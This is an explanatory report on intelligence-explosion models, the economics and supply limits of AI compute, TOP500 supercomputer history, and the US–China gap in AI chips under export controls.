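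In his model, acceleration requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no computing, but research can go no faster than the people who do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing.

Tadepalli estimates capability using time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. He combines the growth of these horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. About half of the growth in horizons came from more compute, so he counts only the part he attributes to software.

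An explosion requires both capability and efficiency improvements to yield a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

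Efficiency progress is also the input on which the evidence differs most. One source implies that the compute AI needs for the same results falls by a factor of 3.2 each year, while another implies a factor of only 1.1. Better measurements of this rate would resolve more of the uncertainty in his model than better measurements of everything else combined.

His model leaves out experimental compute, which is the decisive input in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. The 49% is therefore best read as a result for a world in which AI researchers never have to wait for compute to run experiments. The real-world figure would probably be lower.

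But his model shows that an explosion is possible even when the elasticity is below 1. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, so people remain a bottleneck, but the share of work that needs them keeps shrinking. In the simple example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is one divided by the weight of the fixed input. If that input is compute, the ceiling is 2 at a weight of one half, 4 at a quarter and 20 at a twentieth. Compute's weight could shrink in the same way if AI researchers steadily found ways to make progress with fewer experiments. Davidson's argument depends on this, and no one has yet measured whether it happens.

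### The time each generation takes

AI systems improve in steps, although the growth rule treats improvement as continuous. Researchers have to find a better method, use it to train or modify a model, and put that model to work before it can help find the next method. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

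With a loop strength of 2 and a starting level of 1, the continuous equation becomes infinite after one generation. If each generation instead adds the square of its level only when it finishes, the first five levels are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. Ord proves that if the generation time is fixed, or can't fall below some minimum, growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

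Ord thinks this is unlikely. Some cycles are short, such as rewriting the software around a finished model, but repeating only those would soon use up the improvements they can offer. Others, such as training a large model from scratch, take months. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI takes over research from people and generations get shorter, then settle into faster exponential growth once generations can't get much shorter, and level off as improvements run out.

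This rules out very little that matters in practice. Suppose generations could never take less than three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, and each one made algorithms three times as efficient. Efficiency would rise 81-fold a year on the same chips, compared with about threefold today, even though this would not be an explosion in the strict sense.

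## How does computing power pay for more computing power, and what slows it down?

Chips can lead to more chips through revenue as well as research. The owner of a data centre can use its accelerators to answer customers' questions and write their software, then spend what the customers pay on more accelerators, even if nobody has invented a better chip.

Suppose each dollar of chips earns 60 cents a year after electricity, staff and other running costs, the owner spends all of it on new chips, and 20% of the stock wears out each year. A stock worth $1 then gains 60 cents, loses 20 cents and ends the year at $1.40. It grows 40% a year as long as these numbers hold, which means the loop strength is exactly 1.

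These numbers hold only if demand for computing grows as fast as the stock of chips. The customers who pay most probably come first, so later chips may earn less. If each doubling of the stock cut earnings per dollar of chips by 20%, they would fall from 60 cents to 20 cents after about five doublings. Earnings would then cover only replacements, and growth would stop at about 30 times the original stock. Better AI models tend to raise earnings, because they give customers more reasons to pay for the same amount of computing.

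Cheaper chips help only if the price of AI services falls more slowly than the price of chips. Competitors can buy the same cheap chips and undercut each other. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

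### How fast the stock of AI chips is growing

The world's stock of AI compute has grown much faster than 40% a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. In October, it reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Both figures measure growth in quarterly additions, though the first seems to describe the total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes passages explaining that Epoch AI also got the 3.3x by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

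A slowdown in additions also takes time to show up in the total. In the table below, additions start at an invented level of 1, grow sixfold in 2023 and then grow 2.5x every year.

| Year | Added during the year | Total at the end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7.0x |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1x |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7x |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6x |

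The real figures follow a similar path. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, and its November 2026 figure for growth over the latest year is 2.6x. So 3.3x a year is a fair average since 2022, but about 2.5x a year is a better guide to the present. Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of this, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

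At these rates, wear hardly matters. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. In the table, they make up 86%. Wear would matter much more if growth stopped, because the owner in the example would have to replace a fifth of the stock every year to keep it from shrinking.

Most of the recent growth in compute sales came from bigger budgets. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to roughly $20 billion in sales in the first quarter of 2024. Its data on performance per dollar imply sales of about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when each dollar bought about twice as much computing as in early 2024. Spending therefore grew about 1.9x a year. Performance per dollar grew about 1.5x a year, which is how fast compute sales would have grown on a constant budget.

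*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, because the number of chips in them grew 1.6x a year and each chip became 1.6x faster a year. Their hardware cost rose 1.9x a year, and the power they needed doubled each year.

### Who pays for the growth

At 60 cents per dollar of chips, earnings couldn't pay for growth like this. To get from one unit of compute to 2.6 in a year while losing 0.2, the owner has to buy 1.8 units. Earnings cover 0.6 of them, or a third. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as before, the 1.8 units cost only $1.20, and earnings cover half. The rest has to come from outside the loop. (These shares are slightly too low, because chips bought early in the year start earning before it ends.)

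Anthropic's finances can be examined in detail because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the latest quarter at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic therefore earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, but its other costs were slightly more than the remaining 70 cents. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, so the business was close to breaking even.

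Anthropic rents most of its chips from cloud companies, and the rent helps those companies recover what they paid for the chips. Anthropic's customers are therefore already paying for the chips it uses, but their payments leave little money for adding more. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute, to keep expanding. This equals 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That is roughly the company's entire revenue for a year at the same rate. Anthropic has therefore turned to investors, raising over $107 billion in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

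Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have much larger incomes. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other equipment, 93% more than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report. Their operations brought in $498 billion of cash over the same period, up only 24%. Together they could still barely pay for their equipment themselves, but only because Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares, on which those two had spent over $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

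Much of that cash came from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software. Like money raised by selling shares, it comes from outside the AI loop. These accounts don't separate AI from the rest, so the exact share of AI investment that money earned from AI covers is unknown, but it is almost certainly well below 100%.

The table shows the latest figures. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the four companies' spending plans for the year. The 2027 estimate is from Bank of America, quoted in an Italian report, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

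| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic's compute spending, same quarter | Nearly $10 billion | Unaudited |
| Big four's capital spending, first nine months of 2026 | $497 billion | Unaudited |
| Big four's cash from operations, same months | $498 billion | Unaudited |
| Big four's capital spending, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company plans |
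| Capital spending of the largest data-centre companies, 2027 | Up to $1,163 billion | Bank forecast |

Some of the outside money comes from the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC all took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale, which was part of the $107 billion. Chip-makers invest some of the money they earn from AI companies back into those companies, which can spend it on more chips. This speeds up growth while customers' demand keeps rising, but it makes chip orders a less reliable sign of that demand.

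### Three loops with different delays

At present, the money pays people to design and build more chips. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill ask what would happen if AI and robots did that work too. They distinguish three loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots that build chip factories and everything those factories need. The table gives their own estimates, which they call very rough.

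| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to change the fabs and produce new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10^5 |

These estimates apply once AI does all the work in the loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. The three put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops.

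The production loop gets the highest odds because copying needs no new ideas. If robots can build more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives a loop strength of 1 as long as raw materials don't run short. Any improvement in the robots raises it above 1. The argument is strong for a world with very capable robots, but such robots don't exist yet, and the three expect this loop to be the last that AI takes over.

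The argument for chip technology relies on the historical record, in which each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of calculations per dollar. This is close to the return that Bloom and colleagues found for transistors. Their data gave a loop strength of 1 − 0.2 + h, where h is the extra help that engineers get from computers. If thinking accounts for half of research effort and AI takes over all of it, h is about 0.5 and the loop strength is about 1.3. The figure of one half is invented, however, and h is smaller the more chip research depends on slow experiments in the fab. AI's contribution to real chip projects is still modest.

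The room for growth is how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. For software, the estimate starts from a guess that training the first AI as good as a top human expert takes 10^29 operations, whereas a human learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement. A further 10-million-fold improvement would be possible if software can become much more efficient than the brain, which is very uncertain. Chips could improve about 100-fold with present kinds of technology and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit. Production could grow 100,000-fold using the energy available on Earth, and a further billion-fold if solar panels in space captured all the energy the sun gives off.

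If spending on chips kept growing at its recent rate of 1.9x a year and bought only more chips, production would take about 18 years to grow 100,000-fold. So a production loop that accelerates could still be slow for years. Forethought describes one scenario in which this happens, and another in which software improves about 1,000-fold in a short burst, after which further improvement has to wait for hardware.

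### When weak loops accelerate together

Loops can also strengthen each other. Better software makes AI more useful for designing chips, and better chips give software researchers more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition: growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between research fields, together with the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

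With just two technologies, the condition is easy to derive. Let software have a loop strength of 1 − a when hardware stays fixed, and hardware a loop strength of 1 − b when software stays fixed. If a and b are positive, neither can accelerate alone. Now let 1% more hardware speed up software progress by c%, and 1% better software speed up hardware progress by d%. If software grows at a yearly rate x and hardware at a rate y, then

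- software growth speeds up if cy > ax
- hardware growth speeds up if dx > by

Both are true if y/x lies between a/c and d/b. There is room between these two only if

cd > ab

Suppose both loops have a strength of 0.8 on their own, so a and b are 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If c is 0.5 and d is 0.1, then cd is 0.05 and both technologies accelerate, as long as hardware grows between 0.4 and 0.5 times as fast as software. If d is only 0.05, then cd is 0.025 and growth slows. In this example, the outcome depends on whether a 1% improvement in software speeds up hardware progress by more or less than 0.08%, a difference that would be very hard to measure.

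This helps explain a result from Davidson and colleagues' simple simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. So hardware research wouldn't need to be mostly automated for an explosion, as long as software research was.

The six-year figure comes from a simple simulation and depends on a very large assumption about software. Ord also showed that infinite growth is impossible if each generation of technology takes some minimum time. The condition is more useful than the date because it gives a reason to measure the links between the loops as well as the loops.

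GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, focuses on the economic loop, in which investors pay for compute and research, more compute automates more of the tasks people do, and the extra output pays for further investment. Investors in the model look ahead, so they spend heavily on chips long before the chips bring in any money. This resembles what has happened since 2023. The model's weakness is that it assumes investors know what their money will achieve, while real investors are guessing. GATE also includes the high cost of expanding very fast, which the reinvestment example ignores.

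The size of the economy also limits spending on compute. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and general economic growth among the things that could slow the supply of compute. If the big four's spending of about $730 billion grew 1.9x a year, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2030, around 8% of what the world now produces. Nobody could sustain that unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

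### What limits the supply

More money buys more computing power only if manufacturers can make the chips and there is somewhere to run them. AI chips need processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and running them takes a data centre with enough electricity. The lead times below are approximate and describe new capacity. Expanding an existing plant is usually faster.

| Input | Rough lead time |
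|---|---|
| New fab for processor dies | 3–5 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | More than a year from order to delivery |
| New factory for high-bandwidth memory | 2–4 years |
| New plant for advanced packaging | 1–2 years |
| Electricity | Months with gas turbines on site, several years for a large grid connection |

When one of these inputs is in short supply, extra money mostly raises its price until new capacity is ready. This weakens the reinvestment loop because each dollar of earnings buys less compute. Plants take so long to build that suppliers have to guess demand years ahead, and a chip-maker that expects a boom to end has good reason not to build a $20 billion fab for it.

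Memory and packaging are probably scarcer than processor dies. TSMC also makes dies for phones and laptops, so it can shift some of that capacity to AI, whereas AI accelerators are already by far the biggest users of high-bandwidth memory.

In late 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI. Prices support this. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term ones. Short-term customers wouldn't have to pay so much extra if chips were sitting idle.

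Chip production could still rise quickly. The same Epoch AI page estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because these chips were also more powerful, their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom must have found enough memory and packaging for them, but it might have taken some from competitors, so the increase doesn't show that the shortage was over.

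Some buyers had money to spend but couldn't get computing capacity on time. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". This suggests that data centres were late, though it's unclear from the phrase whether buildings, electricity or chips caused the delays.

Electricity hasn't stopped growth so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3x a year. Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. In 2024 xAI had the first part of Colossus running within about four months, partly on gas turbines brought to the site. But turbines have long waiting lists too, and supplying enough power gets harder as the amounts increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing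 the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted enough AI chips at the start of 2026 to draw over 10 gigawatts. If that doubled every year, it would reach 320 gigawatts after five years, about two thirds of the average electricity consumption of the United States.

Memory and packaging are the most likely limits on the number of chips in late 2026, with data centre delays almost as likely, though the evidence for this order is indirect. The order will probably change. Packaging plants are quick to build, so any shortage there should ease first. If demand keeps growing 2.5x a year, the industry will then need more processor dies than it can divert from other uses, and supply will depend on fabs and lithography machines that companies should already have ordered.

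### If demand or money runs out first

A lack of customers or investors could also stop the growth before a shortage of supply does. The four big companies' capital spending grew 93% in a year, while their cash from operations grew 24%. If both grew at the same rates again, the companies would spend about $960 billion in the first nine months of 2027 and take in about $620 billion from operations. They would have to borrow or raise the remaining $340 billion.

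Alphabet, Meta and Amazon now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital spending, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Microsoft still had cash left over. These four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise another $180 billion between them.

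The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting these results. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their issue price in November but fell back during the day, and the Nasdaq index lost 2.3%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports doubts about whether these investments will pay off soon and whether Anthropic can keep growing while open-source companies offer cheaper tools.

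Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than its spending on compute, but that could change quickly. Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, and even the slower rate amounts to 4.7x a year. If growth fell by the same proportion again, to about 15% a quarter, revenue would grow only 1.7x or 1.8x a year, far too slowly to support spending that grows 4x a year. Anthropic's five largest customers also provide about a quarter of its revenue, so decisions by a few customers could change its growth substantially.

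However, there is good evidence that finance is not yet the limit. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed and still sold $81 billion worth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. High prices for short-term compute also suggest that, in late 2026, the industry was short of chips rather than customers. Finance looks more likely to become the limit in 2027 or later, especially if capital spending rises as much as Bank of America expects.

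Much of the growth depends on outside money, so a loss of confidence would slow it sharply. In the reinvestment example, an owner whose stock grows 2.6x a year buys $1.80 of new chips for each dollar of existing ones, at constant prices. Without outside money, the owner could buy only 60 cents' worth. The stock would still grow 40% a year, but chip-makers would lose two thirds of their sales. Those sales also pay for research on the next chips, so a slump in finance could also slow the improvement of chips. The chips already in data centres would keep running, and if their owners went bankrupt, someone else could buy them cheaply.

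## Have countries with the most computing power kept their lead?

If computing power compounds strongly, a country that pulls ahead should get harder to catch every year. The TOP500 list, which has ranked supercomputers every June and November since 1993, provides a rough test of this. An American machine came first in 38 of the 68 editions up to November 2026, a Japanese one in 17 and a Chinese one in 13. The three countries took the lead from one another 14 times.

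### Fourteen changes of country

The first leader was an American machine, the CM-5, which ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion operations per second), according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. The table shows every later change in the leading country and the new leader's speed relative to the second-place machine.

| List | New leader | Machine | Speed relative to second place | Years before another country led |
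|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 2.1x | 0.5 |
| June 1994 | United States | Paragon | 1.2x | 0.5 |
| November 1994 | Japan | Numerical Wind Tunnel (upgraded) | 1.2x | 2.5 |
| June 1997 | United States | ASCI Red | 2.9x | 5 |
| June 2002 | Japan | Earth Simulator | 5.0x | 2.5 |
| November 2004 | United States | Blue Gene/L | 1.4x | 6 |
| November 2010 | China | Tianhe-1A | 1.5x | 0.5 |
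| June 2011 | Japan | K computer | 3.2x | 1 |
| June 2012 | United States | Sequoia | 1.6x | 1 |
| June 2013 | China | Tianhe-2 | 1.9x | 5 |
| June 2018 | United States | Summit | 1.3x | 2 |
| June 2020 | Japan | Fugaku | 2.8x | 2 |
| June 2022 | United States | Frontier | 2.5x | 4 |
| June 2026 | China | LineShine | 1.2x | Still first |

(In November 2004 the second machine was American too. Blue Gene/L was twice as fast as the Earth Simulator, which had dropped to third.)

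Some of these changes in the lead took only a small upgrade. In June 1994, the Paragon reached 143.4 gigaflop/s and the Numerical Wind Tunnel 124.0 (TOP500, 1994). Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory then added 27 processors to the Numerical Wind Tunnel and regained first place. A year later the machine still led, by 170.0 gigaflop/s to 143.4 (TOP500, 1995). ASCI Red had a much larger lead, at 1,068 gigaflop/s against 368.2 for the best Japanese machine (TOP500, 1997).

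Countries' large leads in computing power haven't lasted longer, on average, than small ones. The six leads that began at twofold or more lasted an average of 2.5 years, as did the seven smaller leads that have ended. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison.

Countries lose the lead partly because the whole field moves so fast. From the CM-5 to LineShine, the top speed rose about 37-million-fold in 33 years, doubling every 16 months. At that pace, a machine twice as fast as its nearest rival has a 16-month lead, and its country has to build another one to stay first for longer. The United States did this between 2004 and 2010 with three machines in a row, and China did it between 2013 and 2018 with Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight. The longest periods at the top therefore depended on continued government funding.

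Governments could also buy much of what they needed from the country they were trying to overtake. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 ran largely on American chips, and in November 2015 all but one of China's 109 listed systems had American processors. In April 2015, the United States blocked the sale of Intel's chips to several Chinese supercomputing centres. Even so, TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, took first place 14 months later. Its designers must have started long before the ban, so the ban can't be the reason China built it.

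### The Earth Simulator

Japan's Earth Simulator began operating in Yokohama in March 2002. NEC built it from 5,120 vector processors, which apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers. Scientists used it to simulate the climate, the oceans and the Earth's interior. It reached 35.9 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second), five times the speed of the previous leader, the American nuclear-weapons computer ASCI White, and no other country has taken the lead by such a margin.

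Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the TOP500, called Japan's Earth Simulator "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans in 1957. Congress held hearings and passed an act to fund high-end computing at the Department of Energy, but President Bush didn't sign it until 30 November 2004, a few weeks after IBM's Blue Gene/L had regained first place for the United States with 70.7 teraflop/s. IBM and its government partner had announced Blue Gene/L in 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running. The political response therefore came too late to produce the machine that ended Japan's lead, although it may have helped later American ones.

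When computing power doubles every 16 months, a fivefold lead should last about 37 months, but the Earth Simulator lost first place after 29. IBM overtook it with more than 32,000 slow, power-saving processors adapted from a design for embedded devices such as network equipment. The Earth Simulator's NEC processors were each much faster, but few customers needed them, so NEC had to recover the cost of developing them from a small market. IBM could build on technology that ordinary customers were already paying for.

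Japan's chip industry shrank before, during and after the Earth Simulator's time as the world's fastest computer. By the Japanese government's figures, Japan's share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about 10% in 2019. NEC, which built the Earth Simulator, split off most of its chip business in November 2002, while the machine was still the fastest. NEC had combined its memory business with Hitachi's to form Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. In 2009, NEC withdrew from the K computer project because of the cost. Fujitsu made K's processors in Japan, but when Fugaku was the fastest computer on the list in 2020, no factory in Japan could make its chips, which came from TSMC in Taiwan.

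The Earth Simulator is a clear example of why a country's rank in supercomputing is a bad way to judge its ability to make chips. But it is a poor test of whether computers help chip designers, because researchers used it to study the climate and earthquakes. Even if NEC's chip engineers had used it, faster simulation wouldn't have increased demand for their products.

### LineShine

China returned to first place with LineShine, which, unlike its main rivals, has no accelerators. Its general-purpose processors also contain units for multiplying matrices. The table uses figures from TOP500 (2026) and, for the other two tests, from IT-Online's reprint of the June announcement.

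| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, high precision (exaflop/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Mixed precision (exaflop/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Test with heavy movement of data (petaflop/s) | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |

LineShine is the better machine for many scientific calculations, but El Capitan is faster at the less precise arithmetic used in AI models. El Capitan does this mixed-precision arithmetic 9.2 times as fast as the arithmetic in the main test, while LineShine does it only 3.6 times as fast. Two other American machines, Aurora and Frontier, also beat LineShine on mixed precision, with 11.6 and 11.4 exaflop/s.

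Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) presents LineShine's lack of accelerators as an advance, because a machine with separate accelerators loses time moving data to and from them. Tom's Hardware attributes China's recent series of all-CPU machines largely to American bans on selling it GPUs. Both explanations can be true. Japan's Fugaku has no accelerators either, although Japan could buy them freely, so the design has technical merit. But a country that could buy the best accelerators would probably want some in a machine meant for AI as well as science.

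A team under Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University developed LineShine, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). It is less certain who designed and made its processor, the LX2. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives detailed specifications but notes that the "fabrication process, and manufacturer are not stated". Morgan's *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026) names the Chinese technology company Huawei as co-designer without giving a source. Tom's Hardware reports that the analysis firm Jon Peddie Research also attributes the chip to Huawei, and that an earlier phase of the project reportedly ran on Huawei servers. Huawei is therefore the most likely designer, but the supercomputing centre hasn't confirmed it.

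The evidence about which factory made the chip is weaker. The usual guess is SMIC, China's leading contract chip-maker, using a process that the industry calls 7-nanometre class. People reach this guess by elimination, because export controls keep China from using TSMC for such a chip or buying extreme ultraviolet machines. LineShine's efficiency fits the guess. It performs about 52 billion operations per second for each watt, close to the 55 billion of Frontier, a 2022 machine whose accelerators TSMC made on a process of similar age. But efficiency depends on a chip's design as well as the process used to make it, so it doesn't identify the factory on its own.

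Wherever its chips came from, LineShine needed only about 45,000 processors (13.79 million cores at 304 per processor). A chip-maker with a low yield can make that many if a government covers the cost of the faulty ones, but supplying a country with AI chips takes millions of them.

LineShine's lead over El Capitan would last four or five months at the historical pace. It may last longer, because the speed of the fastest supercomputer has been growing more slowly. That speed took four years to double after Frontier's debut in June 2022.

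### What the list leaves out

Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* counts 18 Chinese systems in the November 2026 list, the seventh most of any country, against 163 American ones. China ranks second by total speed, but LineShine alone provides over 90% of its total.

Much of this reflects what China chooses to report. In November 2019 it had 228 systems on the list, more than any other country, and it can't have switched off nearly all of them since then. TechSpot writes that Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023, but the practice must have begun earlier if Morgan's account is right. He estimates that the Chinese machine OceanLight reached 1.22 exaflop/s by March 2021, and that a prototype of another, Tianhe-3, reached 1.3 that October and about 1.57 by the end of 2023.

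Morgan's figures would put China first from June 2021 until El Capitan arrived in November 2024. The official leaders in that period were slower. Fugaku led the list in June 2021 with 0.44 exaflop/s, and Frontier took over a year later with 1.1. The American lead, which runs from 2022 to 2026 on the official list, would shrink to a year and a half. Morgan's figures are estimates and partly rumours, since nobody submitted official results, but OceanLight was real, and a team that used it won a major supercomputing prize in 2021.

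The TOP500 list barely changed between June and November 2026. The top ten stayed the same, and TOP500 wrote that "No other big system from China was reported". Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the project began, and that the combined speed of all 500 rose just 4.4% in six months. The world's AI compute must have grown by more than half over the same period.

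The TOP500's compilers say the AI boom is weakening the ranking, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. AI companies buy so much memory and so many advanced chips that other buyers struggle to get them, and few AI companies submit their own data centres to the ranking. They have little reason to, because the main test measures high-precision arithmetic that they rarely use, and running it would take thousands of expensive chips away from paying customers.

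According to Dongarra's specifications, LineShine can perform about 40 billion billion 8-bit operations per second. That is equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s, the chip used as a unit for measuring AI data centres. ITPro gives a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents for the two largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. LineShine, the world's first-ranked supercomputer, therefore has about 1% of the AI computing power of these two American data centres combined.

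National shares of AI compute look very different from the TOP500 for this reason. Tom's Hardware and ITPro both cite Epoch AI's estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. LineShine's first place hardly affects these national shares. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (June 2026), experts read the result more as a sign that Beijing wants to show self-sufficiency than as a measure of its standing in AI.

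### How large is the gap in AI chips?

Together, several estimates suggest that the five American companies had roughly six times as much computing power as all of China at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's figures suggest the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would mean the five companies owned about 12 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million. Without the smuggled chips, the ratio would have been about nine to one.

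These figures count chips by owner, but Chinese companies also use chips they don't own. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cites reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. If Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power this way, the gap in usable computing power is smaller than six to one.

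It is hard to tell whether the total gap has widened under the controls, because no published series tracks the ratio in the same way for every year since 2022. Individual chips are easier to compare. Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured in 2019, could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100, from the following year, could perform 312 trillion, about 1.2 times as many. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. By 2025 Huawei's best AI chip, the 910C, could perform about 800 trillion by joining two dies. Nvidia's B200, already in mass production by then, could perform about 2,250 trillion, or 2.8 times as many.

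Huawei doesn't expect to catch up with Nvidia soon. In September 2025 it announced a chip for late 2028 that should perform about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, already performs about 4,500 trillion. Under its own plan, Huawei would be more than four years behind on this measure, whereas in 2019 the two companies were roughly level. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds of chips into one system, though this uses more electricity.

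The processes used to make these chips have improved slowly. SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023. Almost two years later, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that the chip in Huawei's new laptop was made with the same process. At the end of 2025 it found a newer SMIC process in a phone, but the circuits were less densely packed than those TSMC had been making for about five years.

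China's output of AI chips is also uncertain. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to give a low number, and some private estimates were several times higher. The main constraint may have been high-bandwidth memory rather than processor dies, as *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues. LineShine would have avoided most of that problem, since each of its processors has only 32 gigabytes of such memory, compared with 80 for an H100.

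### Legal, smuggled and rented chips

US controls on chip exports to China have changed too often to count as one policy. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions that it could still sell, and a year later the government restricted those too. Nvidia then offered the H20, which performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 but has faster memory. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

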